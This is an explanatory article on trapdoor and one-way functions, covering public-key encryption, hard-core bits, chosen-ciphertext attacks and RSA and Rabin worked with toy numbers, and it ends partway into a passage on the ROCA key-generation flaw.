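# Trapdoor functions and secret knowledge that separates a producer from a checker

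## One-way functions, trapdoors and who holds the secret

A trapdoor function is a function that anyone can compute quickly but that nobody can feasibly run backwards without a short secret, the trapdoor. Whoever creates the function also creates the secret. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange private messages over an open network, and digital signatures both grew out of this idea in the 1970s. Related kinds of secret let someone prove a claim without revealing the evidence, or check the work of an untrusted computer. AI safety researchers have used the idea to think about AI systems that know things their overseers cannot easily check.

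Multiplication is a simple example of a function that is hard to reverse. Anyone with a pencil can multiply the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633. To recover the primes from 8,633, someone can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, reaching 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt. The difference in effort grows quickly as the primes get larger. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly, while trial division would have to test more than 10²⁹⁶ primes. Much better factoring methods exist, but no published one can factor a product of that size on an ordinary computer in any useful time. Diffie, in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, credits the computer scientist Donald Knuth with suggesting the example.

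### Easy, infeasible and negligible

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a random input. Suppose someone picks x at random, computes y = f(x) and hands over y along with a full description of f. The function is one-way if no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces y, except with negligible probability. The input found doesn't have to be the original x. Diffie and Hellman (1976) stressed this point in *New Directions in Cryptography* because a function can lose information and still be trivial to invert. For example, if f sends every input to the same output, inverting it is trivial because any input is a correct answer, even though nobody can tell which x was picked.

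*A Course in Theory of Cryptography* (Garg, 2024) defines "efficient" and "negligible" in terms of a security parameter n, a number that fixes the size of the problem, such as the length of the primes. An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below every inverse power of n, such as 1/n² or 1/n³. A 1/n³ chance of success is therefore not negligible, and an attacker who has one can make n³ attempts and still be efficient. A chance of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, because no efficient number of attempts makes success likely. Cryptographers cannot require the chance to be zero, since a blind guess at an n-bit input is right at least once in 2ⁿ times.

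When n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, n³ steps take a millisecond and 2ⁿ steps take about thirty trillion years.

These definitions describe what happens as n grows and guarantee nothing about any particular n. Garg points out that a one-way function changed to output 0 on every input up to some fixed length, however large, would still satisfy the definition. Anyone who deploys such a function therefore needs an estimate of how much computation the best known attack needs at the actual key size.

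### A second example: the discrete logarithm

Modular arithmetic is the arithmetic of remainders. To work modulo 17, divide each result by 17 and keep the remainder, so that 5 × 7 = 35 becomes 1. The successive powers of 3 modulo 17 are

3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2, 6, 1.

Every number from 1 to 16 appears once, in no obvious order. Computing 3¹³ takes five multiplications. Repeated squaring gives 3² = 9, 3⁴ = 13 and 3⁸ = 16, and then 3⁸ × 3⁴ × 3 = 12. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover the exponent 13 from 12. Here one can read the exponent off the list, but with a large prime the list is far too long to write down.

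Diffie and Hellman calculated that, for a prime of 200 bits (binary digits), computing the function takes at most 400 multiplications. Reversing it by the best method they knew took about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or roughly 10³⁰.

### Why infeasibility is an assumption

Nobody has proved that either of these functions is one-way, or that any one-way function exists. As Garg notes, such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. Anyone can quickly check a proposed inverse x by computing f(x), so if quick checking always implied quick solving, every easily computed function would be easy to invert.

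A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography. It would show that some instances of a problem are hard, but a cryptographer needs almost every randomly chosen instance to be hard. Diffie and Hellman illustrated this with the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. In general this is as hard as any problem in NP. But if the list is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the answer is the total written in binary.

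Cryptographers rely on a history of failed attacks instead of a proof, so new attacks can change their estimates of security, as happened with the 1976 estimate for discrete logarithms. In 1988 Diffie reported that an attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁰ operations for a prime of 1,000 bits, five times the earlier length. By his formula, a 200-bit prime would take on the order of 10¹¹ operations to break, which is too few to offer any protection. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could both factor integers and take discrete logarithms efficiently.

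In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some of the encryption now used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA, the best-known system based on factoring, or elliptic curves, which support a variant of the discrete logarithm problem.

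### Adding the trapdoor

Nothing in the definition of a one-way function gives anybody a way back. A trapdoor function adds one, and it consists of three algorithms:

- Generate takes the security parameter n, makes some random choices, and outputs a public description s of a function together with a secret t, the trapdoor.
- Evaluate takes s and an input x, and outputs y.
- Invert takes t and y, and outputs x.

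Garg lists a fourth algorithm, which only describes the set of allowed inputs. Invert must recover x from y, failing with at most negligible probability. An efficient attacker who has s and y but not t must have only a negligible chance of finding a random x. Each user runs Generate separately, so each has a different function and trapdoor.

A trapdoor permutation is a trapdoor function that maps a set one-to-one onto itself. Every y in the set therefore comes from exactly one x, which the holder of the trapdoor t can find.

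Multiplying two primes is not a trapdoor function in this sense, because the primes are the input and there is no separate secret. RSA uses the prime factors as the trapdoor for a different function.

The trapdoor is a piece of information, and its holder need not be cleverer than anyone else. Diffie and Hellman compared it to the combination of a lock. Someone who knows the combination can open in seconds a lock that would take a skilled locksmith hours, but someone who forgets it has no advantage over a stranger.

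### The 1976 proposal

Diffie got the idea from two older security techniques. Military radars identified friendly aircraft by sending a random challenge and checking that the reply was a correct encryption of it. An eavesdropper learned nothing reusable, but an enemy who captured the radar got the key. Computer systems had begun to protect passwords by storing f(password) for a one-way function f and comparing it with f of whatever the user typed. A thief who stole the file got no passwords, but an eavesdropper on the login did. Diffie wanted protection against both theft and eavesdropping, and realised that he would have it if the challenger could check answers to questions it could not answer itself. With a trapdoor function f, the challenger can pick a y, ask for the matching x, which only the holder of the trapdoor can find, and check the reply by computing f(x).

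When Diffie and Hellman published the proposal in 1976, they had no practical example of such a function and called the problem "still largely open". Their closest example was one they described as useless. The user encrypts a message of n bits by multiplying it by an n × n matrix, a square grid of bits, and decrypts it with the inverse matrix. The two matrices are easy to create together by applying a random series of steps and then undoing them. Encryption takes about n² operations, but working out the inverse from the public matrix takes only about n³, so an attacker has to do just n times as much work as an honest user. For the attack to take a million times as much work as encryption, n would have to be about a million, and the public key would be a trillion bits long.

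They did have a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key, using the discrete logarithm and no trapdoor. Modulo the toy prime 17, Alice picks 13 and announces 3¹³ = 12, while Bob picks 6 and announces 3⁶ = 15. Alice then computes 15¹³ and Bob computes 12⁶, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 12 and 15, but not 13, 6 or 2. Later the same year the cryptographer Ralph Merkle began building a trapdoor into the knapsack problem, and RSA soon followed.

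### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, so that nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, or two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are far more long messages than short strings. Diffie and Hellman's sketch compressed a million bits to about 50, so each output would correspond on average to 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵⁰ messages. Fifty bits is far too short now, since a computer can try 2⁵⁰ inputs, and common hash functions output 256 bits or more. A hash function has no trapdoor. It is used to show that a document has not changed. An author can publish the hash today and the text next year, and anyone can check that the two match. Outsiders who can guess the text could test their guesses against the hash, so if that is a risk, the author should add a long random string to the text before hashing.

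A digital signature combines a hash with a trapdoor permutation. The signer hashes the message to get y, uses the trapdoor to find the x with f(x) = y, and attaches x to the message. Anyone can compute f(x) and compare it with the hash, but only the signer could have found x. Hashing shortens what has to be signed and also makes forgery harder. Without it, a forger could pick any x, compute y = f(x), and present x as a signature on the "message" y. The message would usually be gibberish, but the signature would pass the check. With the hash, the forger would also need to find a message that hashes to y.

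### Witnesses and interactive proofs

A witness is information that lets anyone check a claim quickly. For example, the number 89 is a witness to the claim that 8,633 is not prime. Some claims have no obvious short witness but can be checked through a conversation called an interactive proof. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier asks the prover questions, using random choices that the prover cannot predict.

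Garg gives an example with two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one graph into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it was. If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled copy gives no information about which graph was chosen, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

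Two properties make this a proof. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover tries. In the graph example, soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but only if the verifier keeps the coin toss secret, because a prover who could see it would pass every round.

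### Four places to keep a secret

In the graph example the checker holds the secret, and in encryption the maker of the key does. The prover can also hold the secret, as in a zero-knowledge proof, where the prover shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, including the witness. Diffie and Hellman also warned that the designer of a cipher could keep a trapdoor to it, sell the cipher to a client as secure, and read the client's messages. They saw little evidence that such ciphers existed, but advised remembering the possibility when accepting a system from a potential opponent.

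| Who holds the secret | What the holder can do | What others can do | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key's maker (public-key encryption) | Read every message that others encrypt with the public key | Encrypt messages, but not read each other's | Senders trust that the public key really belongs to the intended reader, and that the reader guards the secret. The reader need not trust the senders with any secret. |
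| The prover (zero-knowledge proofs) | Convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing the witness | Check the proof, but learn nothing more from it | The verifier need not trust the prover's word, and the prover need not trust the verifier with the witness. Both usually rely on a hardness assumption. |
| The checker (delegated computation with a designated verifier, whose secret key is needed to check a proof) | Check a worker's result for much less effort than redoing the work | The worker can compute and prove the right result, but has little chance of passing off a wrong one. Outsiders cannot check the proof. | The checker need not trust the worker, but must keep the key from it. Outsiders have to take the checker's word. |
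| Someone unknown to the users (a hidden trapdoor) | Read, predict or forge what the users think is secure | Use the system normally and notice nothing wrong | Users trust whoever designed the system or chose its constants, often without realising it. |

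## Turning a trapdoor function into public-key encryption

Encrypting a message m by sending f(m), where f is a trapdoor permutation that the receiver inverts with the trapdoor, is not secure. Diffie and Hellman proposed this obvious scheme in 1976. Because f(m) is the same every time, an eavesdropper who sees the same ciphertext twice knows that the sender repeated a message. Anyone can also compute f, so if the message is a four-digit PIN, the eavesdropper can compute f on all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches, without inverting f.

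Longer messages are not necessarily safe either. One-wayness only means that nobody can recover an entire random input. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that a function could be hard to invert on random inputs but easy on English sentences, which make up a tiny fraction of all inputs. Its output could also reveal part of the input, even every other bit. They wanted to let people play poker over the telephone, and leaking the colour of a card would ruin the game. In an earlier version, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), they compared a trapdoor function to a handkerchief over the face, since close relatives still recognise the wearer and everyone can see the wearer's height and hair colour.

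The discrete logarithm leaks information in this way. Modulo 17, anyone who sees y = 3ˣ can tell whether x is even by computing y⁸, which is 1 if x is even and 16 if it is odd. For y = 12, squaring three times gives 8, 13 and 16, so x is odd (it is 13). The same test works for large primes, where finding all of x is infeasible.

Adding random bits to the message stops the guessing attack, but according to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, this does not guarantee security. If g is any trapdoor permutation, m is the message and r is the random padding, then f(m, r) = (m, g(r)) is also a trapdoor permutation, because inverting f means inverting g. But the output of f includes m unencrypted.

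### Indistinguishable ciphertexts

Goldwasser and Micali replaced "hard to invert" with a stricter requirement, which cryptographers now usually state as a game:

1. A challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

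An attacker who has the public key chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one picked at random, and guesses which one it was. The scheme has indistinguishable ciphertexts if no efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability more than ½ plus a negligible amount. This property is now called IND-CPA, for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. The two messages must be the same length because longer messages generally have longer ciphertexts.

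If a scheme always encrypts a message the same way, the attacker can win this game by encrypting both messages and comparing the results with the ciphertext it was given. Encryption must therefore use fresh random choices each time, so that every message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts.

Users want a slightly different guarantee, that someone who sees a ciphertext can't efficiently work out anything about the message that they couldn't have worked out without it. Goldwasser and Micali called this semantic security. If 90% of messages are "no", an eavesdropper can guess "no" and be right 90% of the time, but seeing the ciphertext should not help them do better. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme with indistinguishable ciphertexts is semantically secure, and *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a simple proof that the two definitions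 are equivalent.

The University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* explains that a public-key scheme that is secure for one message is also secure for many. Suppose an attacker could tell 100 encryptions of 0 from 100 encryptions of 1. If we replace the encryptions of 0 with encryptions of 1 one at a time, at least one replacement must change the attacker's behaviour by at least a hundredth of the total difference. That replacement changes only one ciphertext, and the attacker could have made the other 99 with the public key, so this amounts to an attack on a single message. It is therefore enough to find a secure way to encrypt one bit.

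### Hard-core bits

A hard-core bit of f is a bit that anyone can compute from x, but that nobody can efficiently predict from f(x) noticeably better than a coin toss. If f is a permutation, f(x) determines x and therefore the bit, so only the difficulty of computing the bit from f(x) keeps it hidden.

No fixed bit of x is hard-core for every f. Lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) give the example of a function that outputs the first bit of x unchanged and applies a one-way permutation to the rest. A one-way function could also leak the XOR of all the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

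In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a bit that works for every one-way function. Choose a random string r of the same length as x and publish it along with f(x). The hard-core bit is the inner product of x and r modulo 2:

⟨x, r⟩ = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ mod 2.

The inner product is the XOR of the bits of x that r selects. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, r selects the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1, so the inner product is 1.

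The proof shows that anyone who could predict this bit could also invert f. *Notes for Lecture 11* (Trevisan, 2009) starts with a predictor that is always right. Given r = 1000…0, which selects only the first bit of x, the predictor outputs that bit. Using n such queries, one for each bit, gives all of x.

Now suppose the predictor is right for only 7/8 of all strings r. It might be wrong on exactly the n strings just used. To find the i-th bit of x, we can instead query it on a random r and on the same r with its i-th bit flipped. The correct answers differ if xᵢ is 1 and agree if it is 0. Each string is uniformly random on its own, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/8, and both are right with probability at least 3/4. We repeat this with new random strings and take the majority result for xᵢ. By Trevisan's calculation, recovering a 1,000-bit x takes about 221,000 queries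 and fails with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

This method breaks down for a predictor that is right only 51% of the time. Each of the two answers could be wrong 49% of the time, so both are guaranteed to be right only 2% of the time. The computer scientist Charles Rackoff found a way to ask one question per vote instead of two. His method chooses ten random strings and tries all 1,024 combinations of guesses for their inner products with x. When the guesses are right, adding the guesses for any subset of the strings gives the inner product of x with the XOR of that subset. This produces 1,023 strings r with known answers, so the predictor has to answer only for r with its i-th bit flipped. Each extra string doubles the number of votes, so a weak predictor does not need many more strings. Wrong guesses do no harm, because anyone can test a candidate x by computing f(x). According to Stanford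 University's *Hardcore Bits*, a 51% predictor is consistent with at most 10,000 candidates.

### Encrypting one bit

Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 12*, uses this bit to build an encryption scheme from any one-to-one trapdoor function:

- **Keys.** The public key is the description of f, and the secret key is its trapdoor.
- **Encrypt.** To send a bit m, choose random x and r, compute b = ⟨x, r⟩, and send f(x), r and m XOR b.
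- **Decrypt.** Use the trapdoor to recover x from f(x), compute b, and XOR it with the last part of the ciphertext to get m.

To see why this is secure, suppose an attacker wins the indistinguishability game with probability ½ + ε. Someone who has f(x) and r and wants to predict the hard-core bit b can pick a random bit c and give the attacker f(x), r and c, which is an encryption of the bit c XOR b. If the attacker guesses that the message is m′, then c XOR m′ is a guess at b, and it is right exactly when the attacker is. Goldreich and Levin's theorem turns this predictor into a method for inverting f, so if f is one-way, no such attacker exists.

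The guarantee is weaker at any particular key size. The time needed to invert f grows with 1/ε², so an inverter built from an attacker who is right 50.1% of the time has to run the attack at least about a million times. The proof rules out that attacker only if inverting f takes longer than all those runs together.

### Longer messages

This scheme is wasteful. If x has 2,000 bits, each bit of the message becomes 4,001 bits of ciphertext, and a one-megabyte photograph becomes about four gigabytes. With a trapdoor permutation, the sender can instead apply f repeatedly and take a hard-core bit from each of x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on. Notes from the University of Washington show that the sender then needs to add only the last value in the chain to the encrypted message. The receiver uses the trapdoor to work back through the chain.

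In practice, senders use the trapdoor function once, to deliver a random key. They encrypt the message itself with a fast symmetric cipher, which uses that same key to encrypt and decrypt. *Public Key Encryption* (Garg, 2026) describes a version in which the sender picks a random x, sends f(x), and uses a hash of x as the key.

The proof for this version treats the hash as a random oracle, a truly random function that anyone can evaluate, but only by querying it. An attacker learns nothing about the key without querying x. If the attacker does query x, they have inverted f, and anyone watching the queries could identify x by computing f on each one. Real hash functions are not random oracles, and Kalai notes that Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. However, she knows of no real-world scheme with such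 a proof that failed when used with a standard hash function.

### Chosen-ciphertext attacks

So far the attacker has only been able to encrypt. A real attacker can also send altered ciphertexts to the receiver and observe how the receiver responds. In the stronger IND-CCA game, the attacker may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it is trying to read.

The one-bit scheme fails this test. Flipping the last bit of a ciphertext gives a different ciphertext, which decrypts to the opposite message. The attacker asks for its decryption and flips the answer.

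Receivers rarely decrypt messages for strangers, so many people considered these attacks theoretical. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that such an attack can work using only the receiver's error messages. His target was SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing web connections. A browser chose a random secret, padded it in a standard format and encrypted it with the server's RSA key. The format began with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight nonzero random bytes, a zero byte and the secret. If a decrypted block did not have this format, the server returned an error.

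Bleichenbacher's attack uses the fact that anyone can turn an RSA encryption of m into an encryption of m × s, modulo a public number N, for any chosen s. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Record a ciphertext that someone else sent to the server.
2. Send the server altered versions of it with different multipliers s, until the server accepts one. A random block has the right format about once in 360,000 tries.
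3. Use the acceptance to narrow down m. The product m × s must begin with 00 02 modulo N, so m must lie in one of a limited set of intervals.
4. Repeat until only one interval is left. Then choose multipliers that cut it roughly in half with each acceptance, which takes about eleven tries each time.

Bleichenbacher estimated that attacking a 1,024-bit key would take about 2²⁰ ciphertexts, or about a million. In tests against a server he simulated, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million.

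The server's one-bit answers let the attacker read a message that only the key's holder should be able to read, or forge the holder's signature, even though the server never sends any of the message or the key. In 2017 Hanno Böck and colleagues used this kind of attack to sign a message with Facebook's private key, according to the security company Paragon Initiative Enterprises.

Hal Finney, a cryptographer, checked three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher. One checked only the padding. Another also checked the length and version number, but it sent different errors for different failures, which still told the attacker whether the padding was valid. Only the third revealed nothing to the attacker. Identical error messages may not be enough, because a server that checks signatures only on messages with valid padding takes longer to reject those messages.

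Bleichenbacher recommended a strong integrity check straight after decryption, and version 2 of the standard adopted a padding method designed to resist these attacks. Garg describes another remedy, the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform. ML-KEM, the US government's post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, uses a variant of it. In the transform, the sender picks a random secret, encrypts the message using a hash of the secret as the key, and encrypts the secret with the public key. The randomness for encrypting the secret comes from a hash of the secret and the encrypted message. The receiver recovers the secret, repeats its encryption, and rejects the ciphertext unless the result matches. An attacker practically has to know the secret already to make a ciphertext that passes, so decrypting it tells the attacker nothing new.

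### Whether a one-way function is enough

One-way functions are enough for symmetric encryption and digital signatures. If they were also enough for public-key encryption, it would not need trapdoor functions. *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (Impagliazzo and Rudich, 1990) gives strong evidence that standard methods cannot prove that one-way functions are enough for public-key encryption. The paper studies key agreement, which Diffie and Hellman had achieved with discrete logarithms. Public-key encryption also makes key agreement possible, since Alice can publish a key and Bob can encrypt a secret with it. So if one-way functions are not enough for key agreement, they are not enough for public-key encryption either.

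Impagliazzo and Rudich imagined a world in which everyone, including an eavesdropper, can query a random permutation as an oracle. This permutation is provably one-way, because the only way to invert it is to keep guessing inputs. They also assumed that P = NP, so nothing except the oracle is hard to invert. They showed that the eavesdropper can break any key agreement scheme in this world.

Eve's method works because Alice and Bob share no secret except what they learn from oracle queries they both make. After each message, Eve invents a random history for the speaker that fits the conversation so far, making up the oracle's answers where she has to. She then sends the queries in that history to the real oracle. If she repeats this enough times, she will almost certainly have made every query that Alice and Bob have in common, including those that determine the secret. A proof that key agreement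 can use any one-way permutation as a black box, by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

Ralph Merkle had already found a scheme that gives Alice and Bob a limited advantage. In one version, Alice computes f at a million random points out of a trillion and publishes the results. Bob tries random points, about a million of them, until one of his results is on her list, then tells her which result matched. Both now know the matching input, but Eve has to search about half a trillion points to find it. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later proved that no scheme of this kind can give more than this quadratic advantage.

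### From encryption back to trapdoor functions

A trapdoor function is enough to build public-key encryption. In the other direction, Gertner, Malkin and Reingold (2001) proved in *On the impossibility of basing trapdoor functions on trapdoor predicates* that no black-box construction can turn an arbitrary public-key encryption scheme into a trapdoor function.

The difficulty is that decryption recovers the message but not necessarily the sender's random choices, whereas inverting a function means recovering the whole input. In the Diffie–Hellman exchange, for example, Alice can compute the shared key but never learns the exponent Bob chose. Deriving the random choices from the message doesn't obviously help, because encryption is guaranteed to be secure only when those choices are independent of the message.

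The computational Diffie–Hellman assumption is that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute the shared key from the two announced numbers. Cryptographers had long known how to build public-key encryption from this assumption, but *Trapdoor Functions from the Computational Diffie-Hellman Assumption* (Garg and Hajiabadi, 2018) gave the first trapdoor function based on it. In outline, the public key contains two puzzles for each bit of the input x, one for each possible value of the bit. Someone who knows x can solve the puzzle that matches each bit. The output contains a hash of x and two slots for each bit, with the solution in the slot for the bit's actual value and a random value in the other. The trapdoor holder made the puzzles and can tell which slot holds the solution, so they can recover x.

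This does not contradict the 2001 result, because Garg and Hajiabadi started from special properties of Diffie–Hellman, not an arbitrary encryption scheme. Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues later found a more general method in *How to Build a Trapdoor Function from an Encryption Scheme*. It works for any encryption scheme whose ciphertexts look random, but it also needs a special kind of pseudorandom generator.

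### What a black-box separation does not rule out

A black-box separation rules out any construction that would work for every function of a given kind. It does not show that any particular scheme is insecure, or that one-way functions can exist in the real world without public-key encryption. Most cryptographers believe both exist.

It also leaves open constructions that use the function's code. Impagliazzo and Rudich gave the example of an identification scheme in which people prove that they know an input x that produces a published value f(x), without revealing x. The proof uses the individual steps of computing f, so it would be impossible if f were only an oracle. Rotem and Segev's *Injective Trapdoor Functions via Derandomization* describes a cryptographic building block that cannot yield a one-to-one one-way function in a black-box way, but does when the construction uses its code,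 under an additional assumption about how hard certain problems are for circuits.

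## Building a trapdoor from factoring

The encryption schemes described so far all need a trapdoor function. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the first practical one in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978). Their function, RSA, raises a number to a fixed power modulo N, and the trapdoor comes from the prime factors of N.

### RSA step by step

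To generate a key:

1. Choose two random primes, p and q. A toy key might use 61 and 53.
2. Multiply them to get N = 3233.
3. Compute (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120.
4. Choose a public exponent e that has no factor in common with 3120, such as 17.
5. Find the private exponent d, for which e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3120.

Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division, also gives d. The divisions are 3120 = 183 × 17 + 9, 17 = 9 + 8, and 9 = 8 + 1. Working backwards gives 1 = 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17, so d is −367, which equals 2753 modulo 3120. As a check, 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.

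The public key is N and e. In real keys, p and q usually have at least 1,024 bits each, and e is usually 65,537. Software finds the primes by drawing random odd numbers and testing them. About one in 355 odd 1,024-bit numbers is prime.

The sender encrypts the message 65 by computing 65¹⁷ mod 3233. Repeated squaring modulo 3233 gives 65² = 992, 65⁴ = 1232, 65⁸ = 1547 and 65¹⁶ = 789, so the ciphertext is 789 × 65 mod 3233 = 2790. The receiver computes 2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 to recover 65.

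Decryption works because of Fermat's little theorem: if p is prime and does not divide m, then mᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Encrypting and then decrypting m gives the remainder of m⁴⁶⁸⁰¹ modulo 3233. Since m⁴⁶⁸⁰¹ is m × (m⁶⁰)⁷⁸⁰, and m⁶⁰ is 1 modulo 61, the result equals m modulo 61. (If 61 divides m, the result and m are both 0 modulo 61.) The same argument works modulo 53, since 46,800 is also a multiple of 52. The result therefore differs from m by a multiple of both primes, and so by a multiple of their product, 3233. Both numbers are smaller than 3233, so they are equal.

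### Why knowing d amounts to knowing the factors

Anyone with the factors can compute d in the same way as the key's owner. It is also possible to go from d to the factors. Someone who has d knows that ed − 1 = 46,800 is a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1), so raising almost any number to that power gives 1 modulo N. Halving 46,800 until it is odd takes four steps and gives 2925. Now pick a number, say 3, raise it to the power 2925 and keep squaring. The results are

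2256, 794, 1.

So 794 is a square root of 1 modulo 3233. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, but modulo a product of two distinct odd primes there are four. The product 793 × 795 = 794² − 1 is a multiple of 3233, but neither 793 nor 795 is, so each is divisible by exactly one of the two primes. Euclid's algorithm gives 61 as the greatest common divisor of 793 and 3233.

Some starting numbers fail. With 2, the value before 1 is −1, which does not help factor N. At least half of all starting numbers work, so a few attempts are enough. A company cannot give its employees different exponents with the same N, because any of them could factor N this way and compute everyone else's d.

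But an attacker can read a single message without d by finding the e-th root of its ciphertext modulo N, and nobody has proved that this is as hard as factoring N.

### Rabin's function

Michael Rabin proposed a function in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979) and proved that inverting it is as hard as factoring N. The function squares its input modulo N. For example, if N = 77, the input 20 gives 15, because 20² = 400 leaves remainder 15 when divided by 77. The inputs 13, 57 and 64 also give 15.

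Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find these roots by working modulo each prime. Modulo 7, 15 is 1, whose roots are 1 and 6. Modulo 11, 15 is 4, whose roots are 2 and 9. Each combination corresponds to one number below 77:

| | Remainder 2 modulo 11 | Remainder 9 modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder 1 modulo 7 | 57 | 64 |
| Remainder 6 modulo 7 | 13 | 20 |

Finding square roots modulo a large prime is also easy. If p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do, one square root of y is y raised to the power (p + 1)/4. Modulo 11, for example, 4³ = 64 ≡ 9, so 9 is a square root of 4.

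The roots 13 and 64 add up to 77, as do 20 and 57. Anyone with 20 can get 57 by subtraction, so learning 57 doesn't help them factor 77, but learning 13 does, because 20 − 13 = 7. In general, if x and z have the same square modulo N, then N divides (x − z)(x + z). Unless z is x or −x modulo N, N divides neither x − z nor x + z, so each is divisible by one of the primes.

If a program can invert Rabin's function with probability ε, we can factor N by picking a random x and giving the program x² modulo N. When it succeeds, it returns a square root z. The program receives only the square, which is equally likely to have come from any of its four roots, so half the time z is neither x nor −x. The greatest common divisor of x − z and N is then a prime factor of N. Each attempt succeeds with probability ε/2, so a program that works 1% of the time factors N after about 200 attempts on average. Therefore,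 if factoring is infeasible, no such program exists.

The proof also yields an attack. If the key's owner will return a square root of any number sent to them, an attacker can choose x, send x², and have an even chance of getting the factors. A chosen-ciphertext attack on plain Rabin encryption therefore reveals the private key. Signers prevent this by hashing the message first, so the attacker cannot choose a number whose root they already know. Signers must also return the same root each time they sign a given message, since two unrelated roots would reveal the factors.

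The argument does not work for RSA because RSA is one-to-one. A program that inverts it on x¹⁷ can only return x, which the person trying to factor N already knows. Whether breaking RSA is equivalent to factoring is still an open question. Boneh and Venkatesan (1998), in *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring*, showed that for small e, a broad class of algebraic methods cannot prove the two problems equivalent unless factoring is easy. Aggarwal and Maurer (2009), in *Breaking RSA Generically Is Equivalent to Factoring*, showed that any attack using only arithmetic modulo N could be turned into a factoring algorithm, but a real attack could also use the binary digits of the numbers. No published attack recovers random RSA inputs faster than factoring N.

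Rabin's function is not a permutation of all the numbers below N, because squaring is four-to-one. But if both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, exactly one of the four roots is itself a square. When N is 77, for example, the root of 15 that is itself a square is 64, which is 8². Squaring is therefore a trapdoor permutation on the set of squares.

### Badly generated keys

Even apart from its size, the toy key above is weak because its primes are too close together. The first whole number above the square root of 3233 is 57, and 57² − 3233 = 16 = 4², so 3233 = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61. Fermat used this method in the seventeenth century. In 2022 Hanno Böck found that it could break some keys in certificates from Canon and Fujifilm printers.

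A more common problem is that two devices pick the same prime. If one has N = 3233 and another has N = 4087, Euclid's algorithm quickly finds their common divisor, 61. It is also fast for numbers of realistic size, where factoring either one alone might be infeasible. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, tested keys collected from across the internet and recovered the private keys of 0.5% of the servers that used TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Many were routers and similar devices that generated a key when first switched on, before they had gathered much randomness. Two devices could start in the same state, choose the same p, and then diverge before choosing q.

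The study covered about 11 million distinct moduli, which make about 60 trillion pairs. To avoid testing each pair, the researchers multiplied all the moduli together to get a number P. For each modulus N, they computed the remainder of P modulo N² and divided it by N. This gives the product of all the other moduli, modulo N. The greatest common divisor of this result and N reveals any prime that N shares with another modulus.

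The ROCA flaw came from a shortcut. Infineon, a chipmaker, supplied a library for smartcards and security chips that generated primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

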